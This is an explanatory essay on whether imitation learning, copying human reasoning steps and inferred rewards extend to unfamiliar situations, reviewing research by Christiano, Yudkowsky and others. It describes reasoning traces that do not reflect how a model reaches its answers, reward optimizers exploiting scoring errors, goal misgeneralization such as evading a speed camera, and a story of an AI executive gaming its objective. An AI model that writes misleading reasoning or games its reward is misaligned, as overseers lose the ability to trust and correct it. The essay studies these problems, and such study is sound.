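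This only works for tasks that Hugh and Arthur can both do in a similar enough way, which Christiano calls the intersection of their abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur, which may be difficult if her reasons are complicated.

Meeting halfway therefore helps a learner that is weaker than its demonstrator, but by itself it can't teach the learner a task that Hugh can't do. For such tasks, Christiano again gives the demonstrator AI help, perhaps combined with breaking hard tasks into steps that people can manage. He suspects that systems trained this way could go far beyond human ability. But the more help the demonstrator has, the further ahead of the learner it gets, and the more it has to hold back for the learner to be able to imitate it.

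### An exact target

The robot in Christiano's example could do the task but couldn't imitate a human. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that it is normal for imitation to be harder than the task. He thinks a Go program that beats Shuusaku, a 19th-century Japanese master, would be easier to build than one a scholar couldn't tell apart from him. A person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. A reader who signs as Eli explained that there are many more ways to match someone's skill than to be indistinguishable from them.

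Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that a language model good enough at prediction could be much more capable than the people it imitates. For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the page has to factor the product, which is far harder. Similarly, a writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict in one pass, word by word. Yudkowsky compared such a model to an actress who can portray someone's mistakes without being prone to them.

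Commenters accepted that training on text can keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Several objected to his stronger claim that the task is harder than being a human. Predicting text perfectly is harder than anything people do, but predicting it about as well as a typical person could is not. One pointed out that an argument about the training task doesn't establish what the trained model is.

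In chess, the same network design can give very different results depending on whether the goal is to imitate people or to play well. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one design for both. A version trained to predict human moves in fast online games was right 57.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for the best earlier system. The same design added more than 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, an engine already far stronger than any human.

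The 57.1 percent is better than it sounds, because people of the same strength choose different moves. If 60 percent of them play one move in a position and 40 percent play another, no predictor can average more than 60 percent there. This should be less of a problem when copying one player, but progress has been slow. *Matilda* (2026) describes an earlier method that gained 4 to 5 percentage points by training on a single player's games, but needed at least 5,000 of them. A newer method works with about 20. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), similar training improved average accuracy by only 0.5 percent.

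### How an imitator can beat its demonstrators

An inexact imitation can also outperform what it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the moves in online chess games, using only games between players rated below a set limit. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This was a large improvement for the 1000-limit model, since a player with a 500-point advantage should score roughly 95 percent.

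The improvement depended on how the models chose their moves. An imitator that samples moves in the same proportions as its demonstrators can't beat the best of them. If all *k* demonstrators are equally likely to act in each situation, its expected reward is simply their average:

$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

Zhang and colleagues instead lowered the temperature setting, which makes the most probable moves even more probable. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

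Always playing the most common human move removes mistakes that players make independently, but reinforces mistakes that many of them share. Suppose a position has 15 legal moves, and each player has a 30 percent chance of finding the best one and a 5 percent chance of playing each of the other 14. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 30 percent of the time, while an imitator that always plays the most common move finds it every time. But if 40 percent of the players make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the most common move, and the second imitator plays it every time.

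The real effect was smaller. At low temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2 percentage points per move, with much larger gains in a few positions, probably those where one blunder decides the game.

A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates 1500-rated players from 2000-rated ones. Better players presumably share more of their weaknesses, such as plans they all miss, and voting can't correct shared weaknesses.

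Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route denoising and add two more. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts incomplete and partly false knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, a model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at low temperature, but did about as well as a single expert at the ordinary temperature.

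An imitator can also combine specialists, which Abreu and colleagues call skill selection. Suppose 1,000 people share a misconception about shipping law and each writes one sentence about it, while 10 shipping lawyers write 200 correct sentences each. The correct sentences outnumber the wrong ones two to one, although almost everyone is wrong. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model which copies the mixture can beat both only if

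$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is how well expert *a* answers question *x*, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the chance that a text about *x* comes from *a*. In other words, the experts must tend to write more about the subjects they know better. In the simulations, models became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts who kept to their subjects, even if each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts.

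The hardest route is skill generalization, in which the model answers a question that no expert could. For example, one expert might know the town where a composer was born and another might know which country the town is in, but neither could name the composer's country of birth. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that single experts knew. It answered 34 percent of the questions that required two experts' knowledge, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy. Rewording the separate facts in more ways raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60 percent right, because each step was then something that one expert knew.

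### An ability nobody has had

These routes all recombine what people can already do. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors gives no evidence that a model could find solutions no human expert could devise, and Abreu and colleagues' account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Today's strongest models don't show how far imitation alone can go, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

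The routes also depend on a shared standard of success. The chess players all wanted to win, and each fact about the fictional world was either true or false, so bad answers were errors that better ones could outweigh. When people disagree because they value different things, the most common answer is only the view of the largest group.

Suppose a model could almost always tell from a short conversation whether someone was lying. People are poor at this, and their habits in job interviews, courtrooms and marriages developed in a world where most small lies go unnoticed. Combining the skills of a detective, a judge and a therapist might make the model even better at detecting lies, but no one in those jobs has had to decide which lies to mention when they could detect nearly all of them.

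Developers could follow Christiano's suggestion and give volunteers the lie detector, then record what they do with it. The demonstrations would be real, but they would show people's first reactions to a power nobody has learned to live with. In a discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one commenter worried that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. A faithful imitator would copy whatever the volunteers did in their first weeks, including things they would regret a year later.

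## Imitating the steps of human reasoning

A volunteer with a working lie detector has plenty of habits for thinking about unfamiliar things, though none for using the detector. She might ask who would be hurt if she mentioned a lie, whether the liar had a good reason, and how she would feel if someone did the same to her. People ask themselves such questions all the time. An imitator trained on how people think through their decisions may therefore have examples of every step in her reasoning, while one trained only on what people decided has no example of this decision.

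Before it takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, an imitator of steps writes down some intermediate thoughts, $z_1$ to $z_k$, known as a chain of thought. The probability that it writes those thoughts and then takes the action is

$$\pi(z_1, \dots, z_k, a \mid s) = \pi(z_1 \mid s)\;\pi(z_2 \mid s, z_1)\cdots\pi(a \mid s, z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

Each factor is a separate imitation problem, and some may be familiar even when *s* is new. At the dark traffic light, a driver might think that the cars on the other road have no signal either, so nobody knows whose turn it is, and that this is like a crossing without lights. An imitator with records of people driving through crossings without lights could then imitate them. But it would first have to produce the comparison, and its records of the working light contain no example of anyone needing one.

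### A card game with bigger numbers

Lin and colleagues tested this idea on the game of making 24 from four cards. They fine-tuned one model on answers alone and another on answers with written reasoning. They then gave the models harder problems. Some included at least one number from 14 to 19, none of which had appeared on a card in training, and others had a fifth card. They trained a third model by reinforcement learning.

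| Training | Qwen: familiar / larger numbers / five cards, % solved | Llama: familiar / larger numbers / five cards, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 61 / 2 / 0 | 71 / 2 / 1 |
| Reasoning | 95 / 80 / 26 | 96 / 80 / 18 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 96 / 84 / 29 | 97 / 82 / 23 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93 / 69 / 22 | 92 / 65 / 37 |

Reasoning helped the models on familiar problems, but it helped far more on problems with larger numbers, probably because the steps were less new to them than the cards. No training card was worth 18, but 18 must have come up often as a subtotal, for example after adding 10 and 8. A model given 18, 5, 4 and 3 can add the first three and subtract the last, and each step resembles one it has seen.

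Adding a fifth card makes the game harder because there are many more formulas to search. If equivalent formulas count separately, there are 7,680 ways to combine four different numbers and 430,080 ways to combine five. A model can know how to do every calculation and still not find the right sequence of them. The five-card test was also the only one in the card game where reinforcement learning beat imitation, and it did so only for Llama.

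The results for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, were less consistent. On the hardest puzzles, with two boxes and a larger grid, Qwen solved 19 percent after training on answers, 28 percent after training on reasoning, and 40 percent after training on reasoning with varied prompts. But with one box on the larger grid, it solved 53 percent after training on reasoning alone, compared with 64 percent after training on answers alone. Training on reasoning alone also didn't stop the model from relying on the wording of its instructions. When the researchers replaced the commands for the four directions with arbitrary symbols, Qwen's success rate was 22 percent after training on reasoning alone and 100 percent after training on reasoning with varied prompts.

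Lin and colleagues were responding to an earlier study in which reinforcement learning generalized better than imitation, but their own comparison doesn't settle which generalizes better. The reasoning their imitators copied came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that they had first trained on each game by reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and kept the correct ones. The imitators were therefore copying the successes of a model trained to maximize reward, not a person. The reinforcement learners were first trained briefly on the same reasoning. In Sokoban, they were rewarded for matching a search algorithm's recorded move, so they too were learning to imitate. Lin and colleagues also picked the best version of each model by its average score on the tests, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

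The experiment is good evidence that copying steps can carry a learner further than copying answers. It contains no evidence about human steps.

### A tree of people

Human reasoning is also limited. *Quiet-STaR* (2024) points out that reasoning written by human annotators offers no clear way to solve problems harder than the annotators can solve. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, described a way to raise this limit by combining the steps of many people.

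Christiano again imagines a human named Hugh, this time with a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. This setup is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered it the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely. Each copy in HCH only has to understand its own question, whereas philosophers who asked what a fully informed person would want had to imagine someone who could hold all the facts in her head without going mad.

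One reader asked how the process ends, since if Hugh simply passes his question on, the copy who receives it will do the same. Another replied that Hugh should answer any question he can and split the rest into smaller ones. A copy who can't make progress can report that. For example, if Hugh wants to prove a conjecture, he might see that it follows from three simpler results and ask for a proof of each. The copies who receive those can split them again until they reach pieces they can prove.

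The message from another civilization could go through the tree in the same way. Suppose it comes from a planet 60 light-years away and Hugh has to advise on whether to reply:

- **Can anyone take back a reply?** No, since nothing can overtake a radio signal.
- **What would we lose by waiting ten years?**
  - *How long would one exchange take?* At least 120 years.
  - *Might the signal stop?* It has repeated daily for a year, so probably not soon.
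  - *Answer passed up:* Very little.
- **Could the senders harm us?**
  - *Could they get here?* Not in less than 60 years after receiving our reply.
  - *Would they want to?* "I don't know how to make progress on this."
  - *Answer passed up:* Possibly, but not soon.

Hugh can now advise the government to wait ten years and study the signal. Nobody has made this decision before, but most of the steps in the reasoning are familiar. People work out travel times, and when waiting does little harm, they often put off a choice they can't reverse.

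The tree doesn't remove everything new about the situation. The senders' motives are still unknown, and splitting that question further would only produce more guesses about strangers. The conclusion may also depend on who chooses the first three questions. Hugh chose them here, but a general might have asked whether a rival country would reply first, and could have reached the opposite conclusion from equally sensible answers. So someone still has to decide whose judgment the tree should extend.

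People disagree about how far this could extend human reasoning. If each copy works for one day and can ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion copies, which together do about 3 million years of work. Christiano guessed that, depending on the person, this might be enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter who had asked him replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

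Nobody can run the tree, because each Hugh would have to pause while his copies worked. Christiano's practical version trains a predictor to guess what a person would say after consulting that same predictor. This version can't be more capable than the underlying predictor, and he suspected it would be less capable. If the copies can ask each other questions in a circle, more than one set of answers will satisfy the definition. One commenter imagined an answer that brainwashes anyone who reads it into repeating it. Every copy would then repeat it, and the definition would still be satisfied. Christiano agreed that developers would have to rule out such cases.

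### People as judges of explanations

Christiano's later proposal, imitative generalization, uses people for a different kind of step. It is meant for cases where there is plenty of data but people can't absorb it.

Suppose a network has to identify dog breeds, and every husky in its labeled photos is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits these photos, but so does "it's a husky if the bottom of the picture is white". An ordinary network may learn the second rule. Nearly everyone would consider the first more plausible, so the proposal has people's judgment break the tie. It searches for the written instructions *z* with the highest total of

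$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

Here $P_H(z)$ is how plausible people find the instructions, and $P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$ is the probability that someone following them would give photo $x_i$ its correct label $y_i$. People can't rate millions of candidate instructions, so models learn to imitate their ratings. People then use the chosen instructions to label new photos, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns to imitate those labels. Because people decide how the instructions apply to the new photos, no network has to extrapolate by itself.

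The main difficulty is that *z* has to contain everything useful that a network could learn and still make sense to a person. Written instructions for recognizing a dog from raw pixels would be enormously long. *z* could instead be a network with notes on what each part detects, such as floppy ears, but people would then have to notice when a note was wrong, for example when a part labeled "husky" was really detecting snow. People are also poor at judging how plausible even simple claims about the world are, let alone thousands of connected ones. For a message from another civilization, there would be no labels, so the result would depend entirely on people's assumptions about aliens.

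### Thinking that nobody wrote down

Copying human reasoning requires records of it, but people write down very little of what they think. In 2023 Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune proposed Thought Cloning, in which an agent learns from demonstrations that pair actions with the thoughts behind them. One part of the agent learns to produce the next thought, and another learns to act on it. In a simulated grid world, the agent did better than plain behavior cloning, especially on tasks unlike those in training. But Hu and Clune generated the thoughts in the demonstrations from the inner workings of a program that solved the tasks, rather than collecting them from people.

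*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) starts from real human actions, such as clicks and typing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received each action with a screenshot and the earlier steps, and wrote a thought that might have led to it. This supplies the missing reasoning with little effort, but the thoughts are guesses.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *ThoughtTrace* that such guesses are often wrong. They had 1,058 people chat with AI models about tasks of their own choosing and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. This produced 10,174 notes. Three leading models then tried to infer the notes from the conversations. Their guesses averaged 2.93 for people's reasons and 2.54 for people's reactions, on a scale from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5. Several reasons usually fit the same message, and the right one often depended on something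 the person never mentioned.

Another approach is to ask people to write more. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked experienced competition mathematicians to solve 50 problems and document their thinking in great detail. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on these written solutions and tested it on 256 other competition problems.

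| Training examples, 50 of each | Problems solved per attempt, % |
|---|---|
| People's detailed solutions | 5.5 |
| The same, with false starts and "But wait..." | 5.0 |
| The same, with simple special cases first | 3.9 |
| The same, with steps in order of discovery | 4.5 |
| A reasoning model's correct solutions | 19.3 |
| A reasoning model's incorrect solutions | 21.2 |

The human solutions were about as long as the model's, and the researchers revised them three times to make them more like real thinking, but none of this helped. Du and colleagues think one reason is that people usually write up a solution after finding it, and so present conclusions before the steps that led to them. The last revision was meant to fix this. The researchers also suspect that the mixture of personal styles made it hard to learn from only 50 examples.

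Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, blame the steps that experts leave out. A person reading "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain" can supply the calculation, but a model that copies such sentences learns to skip it. Training directly on expert solutions made their models worse. They therefore had a copy of the model read each solution and rewrite it with the missing steps. This created a new problem, because a copy that knows the answer tends to force its argument toward it. To discourage this, their training minimizes

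$$D(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{copy with full solution}) - \gamma\, D(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{copy with key results only})$$

where *D* is the KL divergence and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The second copy sees only a list of intermediate results and tends to jump from one to the next, so the student learns to reason less like it. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, this raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts by up to 31 percent. Human expertise can therefore teach a model something, but only after the model has translated it into its own way of reasoning.

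Other studies found much the same. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that models learned better from reasoning written by other models than from correct human reasoning, even when the model-written reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Rewording the human reasoning to sound more like the model also helped. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) looked at tasks where one pattern of reasoning solves every problem, and found that training on model-written explanations worked as well as training on ten times as many human-written ones. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the reasoning that improved models most was also what people found hardest to predict and understand.

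So developers who want a capable model have good reason to train it on reasoning that isn't very human. This is fine for competition mathematics, where only the answer counts, but it is a problem if they wanted to copy the steps to get human judgment in a new situation.

### Thinking aloud

People can also say what they are thinking while they work, so that they don't tidy it up afterward. Psychologists have used this think-aloud method for decades, and language models have made the recordings much easier to analyze.

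Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, studied 72 people who talked through 19 choices between gambles. A language model wrote short programs to explain each person's choices, first from the choices alone and then from the choices and transcripts together. Adding the transcripts made the programs fit held-out choices better on average, and for 69.4 percent of people the best program belonged to a different family from the one found without them. For example, the first program might compare the gambles directly, while the second turns each gamble into a single value and compares those values. Some of these changes may be due to chance in the search. But the result suggests that hearing a person think aloud can narrow down the rules behind her choices, as the motorist's reasons would have at the crossing.

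A larger study, *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, collected 44,038 transcripts paired with risky choices. The transcripts predicted behavior better than classic psychological models, and they guided language models toward more human-like reasoning. Arrington, Solovey and Walker (2026) use recordings from some students to train a tutoring system's model of what students are thinking, so the system needs only ordinary data about other students.

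Training an assistant on people's thoughts is rarer, but Jin and colleagues came close. They took replies that users had privately disliked, had a small model rewrite them based on the users' notes, and trained the model to prefer the new versions. Its win rate on a standard test of following instructions rose from 24.6 to 47.9 percent. When they used the users' next messages instead of the notes, it reached 44.0 percent. But they found 1,000 disliked replies from the notes and only 450 from the messages, so the notes' advantage may come partly from having more examples. The model also learned what people wanted rather than how they think, and Jin and colleagues leave it to future work to train a model to predict the thoughts themselves.

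The data for a closer test already exist. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) recorded 640 people as they tried to make 24 from four numbers, nearly the same game Lin and colleagues used. Training a model on those recordings would show whether learning from human steps generalizes to larger numbers and a fifth card as well as learning from a model's steps did.

Prompting alone doesn't produce human-like thinking. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had GPT-4.1 continue transcripts of students working on problems, some of them in chemistry. The model's continuations had little in common with what the students said, and followed much more smoothly from the earlier text than the students' own words did. Giving the model more of the transcript made its continuations slightly more similar to the students' words, but widened the gap in smoothness.

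That smoothness can hide mistakes. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 1,346 human think-aloud transcripts with about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models. When people got a problem wrong, their reasoning tended to become incoherent, and they commented more on what they did and didn't know. The models' reasoning stayed highly coherent even when their answers were wrong. A supervisor reading a model's reasoning may therefore lack the warning signs that a person's reasoning would give.

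### Errors along the way

Errors can also compound within a single train of thought. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and one error ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds only 37 percent of the time.

People deal with this by checking their work, and a model can do the same. If the model attempted each step three times, with independent errors, and took the majority answer, the 100-step chain would succeed about 97 percent of the time. As with the chess players, though, voting can't fix mistakes that the attempts share.

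Models can also go back and try another approach, but the failed attempt stays in the text they are reading. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) studied ten reasoning models on mathematics and science problems. It found that long failed attempts bias what a model tries next, and that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes when they backtrack. An advantage of Christiano's tree is that each copy passes up only its conclusion, so Hugh never reads the failed attempts. That also means he can't notice when a confident answer came from a bad argument.

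### Acceptable steps, unacceptable plan

Even if every step is correct, the combined result may be something nobody would have agreed to. Suppose a charity asks a tree of helpers how to raise more money. One helper lists donors who have recently lost a relative. Another reports that grieving people give more generously in the first month, and a third writes a warm letter. Each task is ordinary, but together the helpers have designed a way to exploit grieving people.

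Yudkowsky pressed this objection against Christiano's approach. He described a bureaucracy of people who each live for one day and pass messages, with nobody seeing the whole task. If they are collectively running a calculation that none of them understands, their good character can't affect what it does. His test case was an advanced technique for training neural networks. He didn't see how people who could learn only algebra in a day could invent it, except by blindly operating a larger program that contained the understanding they lacked.

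Christiano agreed that well-meaning people can carry out a harmful search without knowing it. But he argued that harmful plans come from a process that selects for something other than what people want, so the aim is to combine helpers in ways that add ability without adding such a process. He thought his underlying disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how well thinking can be divided up, and he hoped experiments on simple tasks would settle it.

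In the charity's case, the person at the top would probably notice the problem, because the whole plan fits on one page. She could also ask another helper how the donors would feel if they knew. Neither safeguard works for a plan too complicated for any one person to understand, and people would most want the tree's help with those plans.

### Whether the steps produce the answer

All of this assumes that a model reaches its answer through the steps it writes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) found that models trained on corrupted reasoning, whose steps had nothing to do with the problem, did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Both did much better than models trained on answers alone. Even the models trained on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave the right answer. Writing steps first clearly helped the models, but those steps were not a reliable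 account of how they reached their answers.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily fix this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers is not enough to make those answers depend on the reasoning. Adding rewards for the reasoning itself made models write more concrete steps and explicit calculations.

Researchers can test how much the steps matter by changing one and seeing whether the answer changes. They can also design a system so that the answer has to depend on the steps. In Christiano's tree, Hugh learns about his smaller questions only from his copies' written answers. A single model has no such restriction, so it could settle on a reply to the aliens in a way that no person would, and then write the careful reasons that a person would have given.

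## How inferred rewards extend to new situations

An imitator needs to work out how a person would act, or at least think, whereas a system with an inferred reward only needs a way to score what happens. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set out early methods for inferring a reward from behavior, saw this as a great advantage. They called the reward, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

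### Scoring what nobody can demonstrate

In an online debate about keeping AI close to normal human behavior, one participant doubted that rewards extend to new situations any better than imitation does. They argued that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. A commenter disagreed, because a person could reasonably give a high score for winning a chess game or curing malaria even if some of the steps were ones that person would never think of.

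A model can also recognize solutions that it can't produce. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start. When given one correct and one incorrect route, the model scored the correct one higher 99.3 percent of the time, but it couldn't write any correct routes itself.

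This may explain why developers get better results from language models by training a reward model first. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this improvement is puzzling, since passing data through a reward model can only lose information. They found most support for the explanation that a rule for checking answers is often simpler than a rule for producing them, and so easier to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well by some simple rule.

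The advantage depends on results being easy to check. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and doctors can count malaria cases. But nobody knows how to tell whether a reply to another civilization was a good idea, so scoring the reply would take as much guesswork as choosing it.

### Two reasons to slow down near a school

Ng and Russell also described the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy. Any observed behavior is optimal under many different rewards.

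A motorist who always slows down near schools may want to protect children, or she may want to avoid fines. The first reward subtracts ten points for driving fast past children, and the second subtracts ten for driving fast past a speed camera. Both subtract one point for slowing down. If every school on her route has a camera and there are no cameras anywhere else, both rewards lead to the same driving. But in a town with cameras only on the highway, a car that had inferred the second reward from her driving would slow down on the highway and speed past the schools. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the car drives competently but pursues the wrong goal.

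An imitator could make the same mistake by learning to slow down for cameras. But a reward optimizer can also find new ways to score well. With the fines reward, it might cover its license plate, which the motorist never did. With the other reward, it might take a street with no school on it, which she would probably approve of.

Records from the second town would show which reward was right. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce this kind of ambiguity. They also proved that a modest change in the surroundings can make a learned reward useless. Suppose that when the motorist brakes on a wet road, the car is equally likely to stop in time or skid. If stopping is worth 0 and skidding is worth −2, braking is worth −1 on average. A reward that gave −2 for stopping and 0 for skidding would have the same average, so we can't rule it out from her driving.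 On a drier road, where the car stops 90 percent of the time, braking is worth −0.2 under the correct reward but −1.8 under the mistaken one.

They prove that if the odds of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average value, provided the reward can depend on what happens after the action. People could settle this case by saying whether they would rather stop or skid, which is a reason to collect comparisons as well as demonstrations.

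### Rewards that survive a change of surroundings

Another remedy is to limit what the reward can depend on. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a well-known source of ambiguity called reward shaping:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows $s$, and $\Phi$ gives every situation a number. The extra terms add reward when the learner enters a situation with a high $\Phi$ and subtract it when the learner leaves. From a given start, they add up to the same total whatever route the learner takes, so they don't change which policy is best. But an inferred reward that scores actions can include these terms as a bonus for particular actions, such as turning left at a certain spot, and that bonus is wrong once a wall has been moved.

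Fu and colleagues' method trains a policy alongside a second network that classifies behavior as the policy's or the expert's. The classification is computed from a reward and a separate shaping term, and the reward can depend only on the situation, not on the action. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the situation, then a reward learned this way that gives the best policy in one environment will still give the best policy no matter how the effects of actions change. The proof assumes that the situations are sufficiently connected to each other. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition of this kind in terms of the rank of a matrix.

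In one test, the researchers moved the opening in a maze wall from the left to the right, and the learner consistently reached the goal only with the situation-only reward. In another, they inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forward, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. An ant trained on the inferred reward learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130. An ant trained on the true reward scored 316, and an imitator's policy, moved unchanged into the damaged body, scored −59. On standard tasks where nothing changed, the imitator did about as well as Fu and colleagues' method.

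These ants practiced in the new body, with the inferred reward as feedback. An AI that had to answer a message from space would get no practice. The proof also covers only changes in how the world responds to actions, so it doesn't cover situations missing from the training environment, such as a school without a camera. Fu and colleagues' restriction wouldn't distinguish between the motorist's two possible rewards, because children and cameras are both part of the situation.

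### Reward models on unfamiliar text

Several recent studies have tested chatbot reward models on inputs unlike their training data. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from standard benchmarks to make them harder and more varied, then had ten reward models score various language models' answers. For each pair of reward models, they picked the ten cases where the two disagreed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which was right. The best reward model agreed with Claude 91.6 percent of the time and the worst 24.9 percent.

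The average of these figures is bound to be about 50 percent, because whenever two models disagree about which answer is better, one of them has to lose. The worst model's low figure therefore doesn't mean that it is usually wrong. The models' order is more informative. The model that came last, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, a standard test, so developers who chose a reward model by its benchmark score could easily pick one that does badly on contentious cases.

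Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 reward models could pick the response that suited a particular user's preferences rather than one most people would like. The best model did so 49.27 percent of the time. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) had models judge a robot's performance from images, then reworded the robot's task without changing its meaning. GPT-5.1's inconsistency score was 0.153 when only individual words changed and 0.300 when the new wording described the task from a different perspective. Models trained specifically to give rewards were much more consistent.

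In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) compared reward models directly with imitators. They collected 1,000 medical questions, each with a sound answer and a harmful one, and labeled the harmful answer as better. They trained reward models on these pairs, including the one that came last in Luo and colleagues' test. They also trained the language models underlying those reward models, either to copy the harmful answers or to prefer them. The table shows how often each model favored the harmful answer in 799 new pairs, most of them about other subjects, such as law or home safety.

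| Model | Llama, % | Qwen, % |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before training | 24.8 | 22.5 |
| Trained to copy harmful answers | 54.2 | 46.3 |
| Trained to prefer harmful answers | 66.8 | 30.0 |
| Reward model | 87.6 | 91.5 |

Before this training, the Llama reward model never scored the harmful answer higher, so 1,000 examples on one subject almost completely reversed its rankings on the others. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell by only 5.3 points. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5 percent of pairs.

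The table's comparison with imitators is imperfect because, for language models, Puri and Prakash measured which answer the model assigned a higher probability, and a model can assign harmful text a high probability without being inclined to write it. The reversal was also weaker further from the training data. On open questions such as what to do when bored, the medically trained Llama reward model favored harmful answers 16.9 percent of the time.

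### An optimizer chooses its own test cases

In these tests, researchers chose the reward model's inputs. During reinforcement learning, those inputs come from the system being trained, which produces more and more of whatever scores well. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may mislead if the benchmark's responses differ from those the trained system writes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to watch for responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks.

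In 2024 Fluri and others studied why optimizing a reward that is accurate on its training data can still produce a bad policy. For example, suppose there are 1,000 plans that people choose equally often. A reward model perfectly scores 999 of them, whose true values are between 0 and 1, but it gives a score of 2 to the last plan, a disaster worth −10. The model's average error is only 0.012, so it would pass almost any test of average error. But an optimizer that compares all the plans will choose the disaster every time, while an imitator that picks plans as often as people do will choose it one time in 1,000. If the disaster were one plan in a million, the average error would be much smaller, but an optimizer that found the plan would still choose it.

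The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a stranger failure in a story about a company that trains an AI chief executive to maximize its stock value, using examples of good and bad business decisions. The AI avoids the obvious cheats, such as hacking the stock ticker. Instead, it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, which act as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting, having planned everything that follows. The public is appalled, the government bans the bears, and the company closes for good, leaving the shareholders with the only bears in existence. The bears bring their owners prestige, listen to their problems, and run their social media accounts so well that the owners become more popular.

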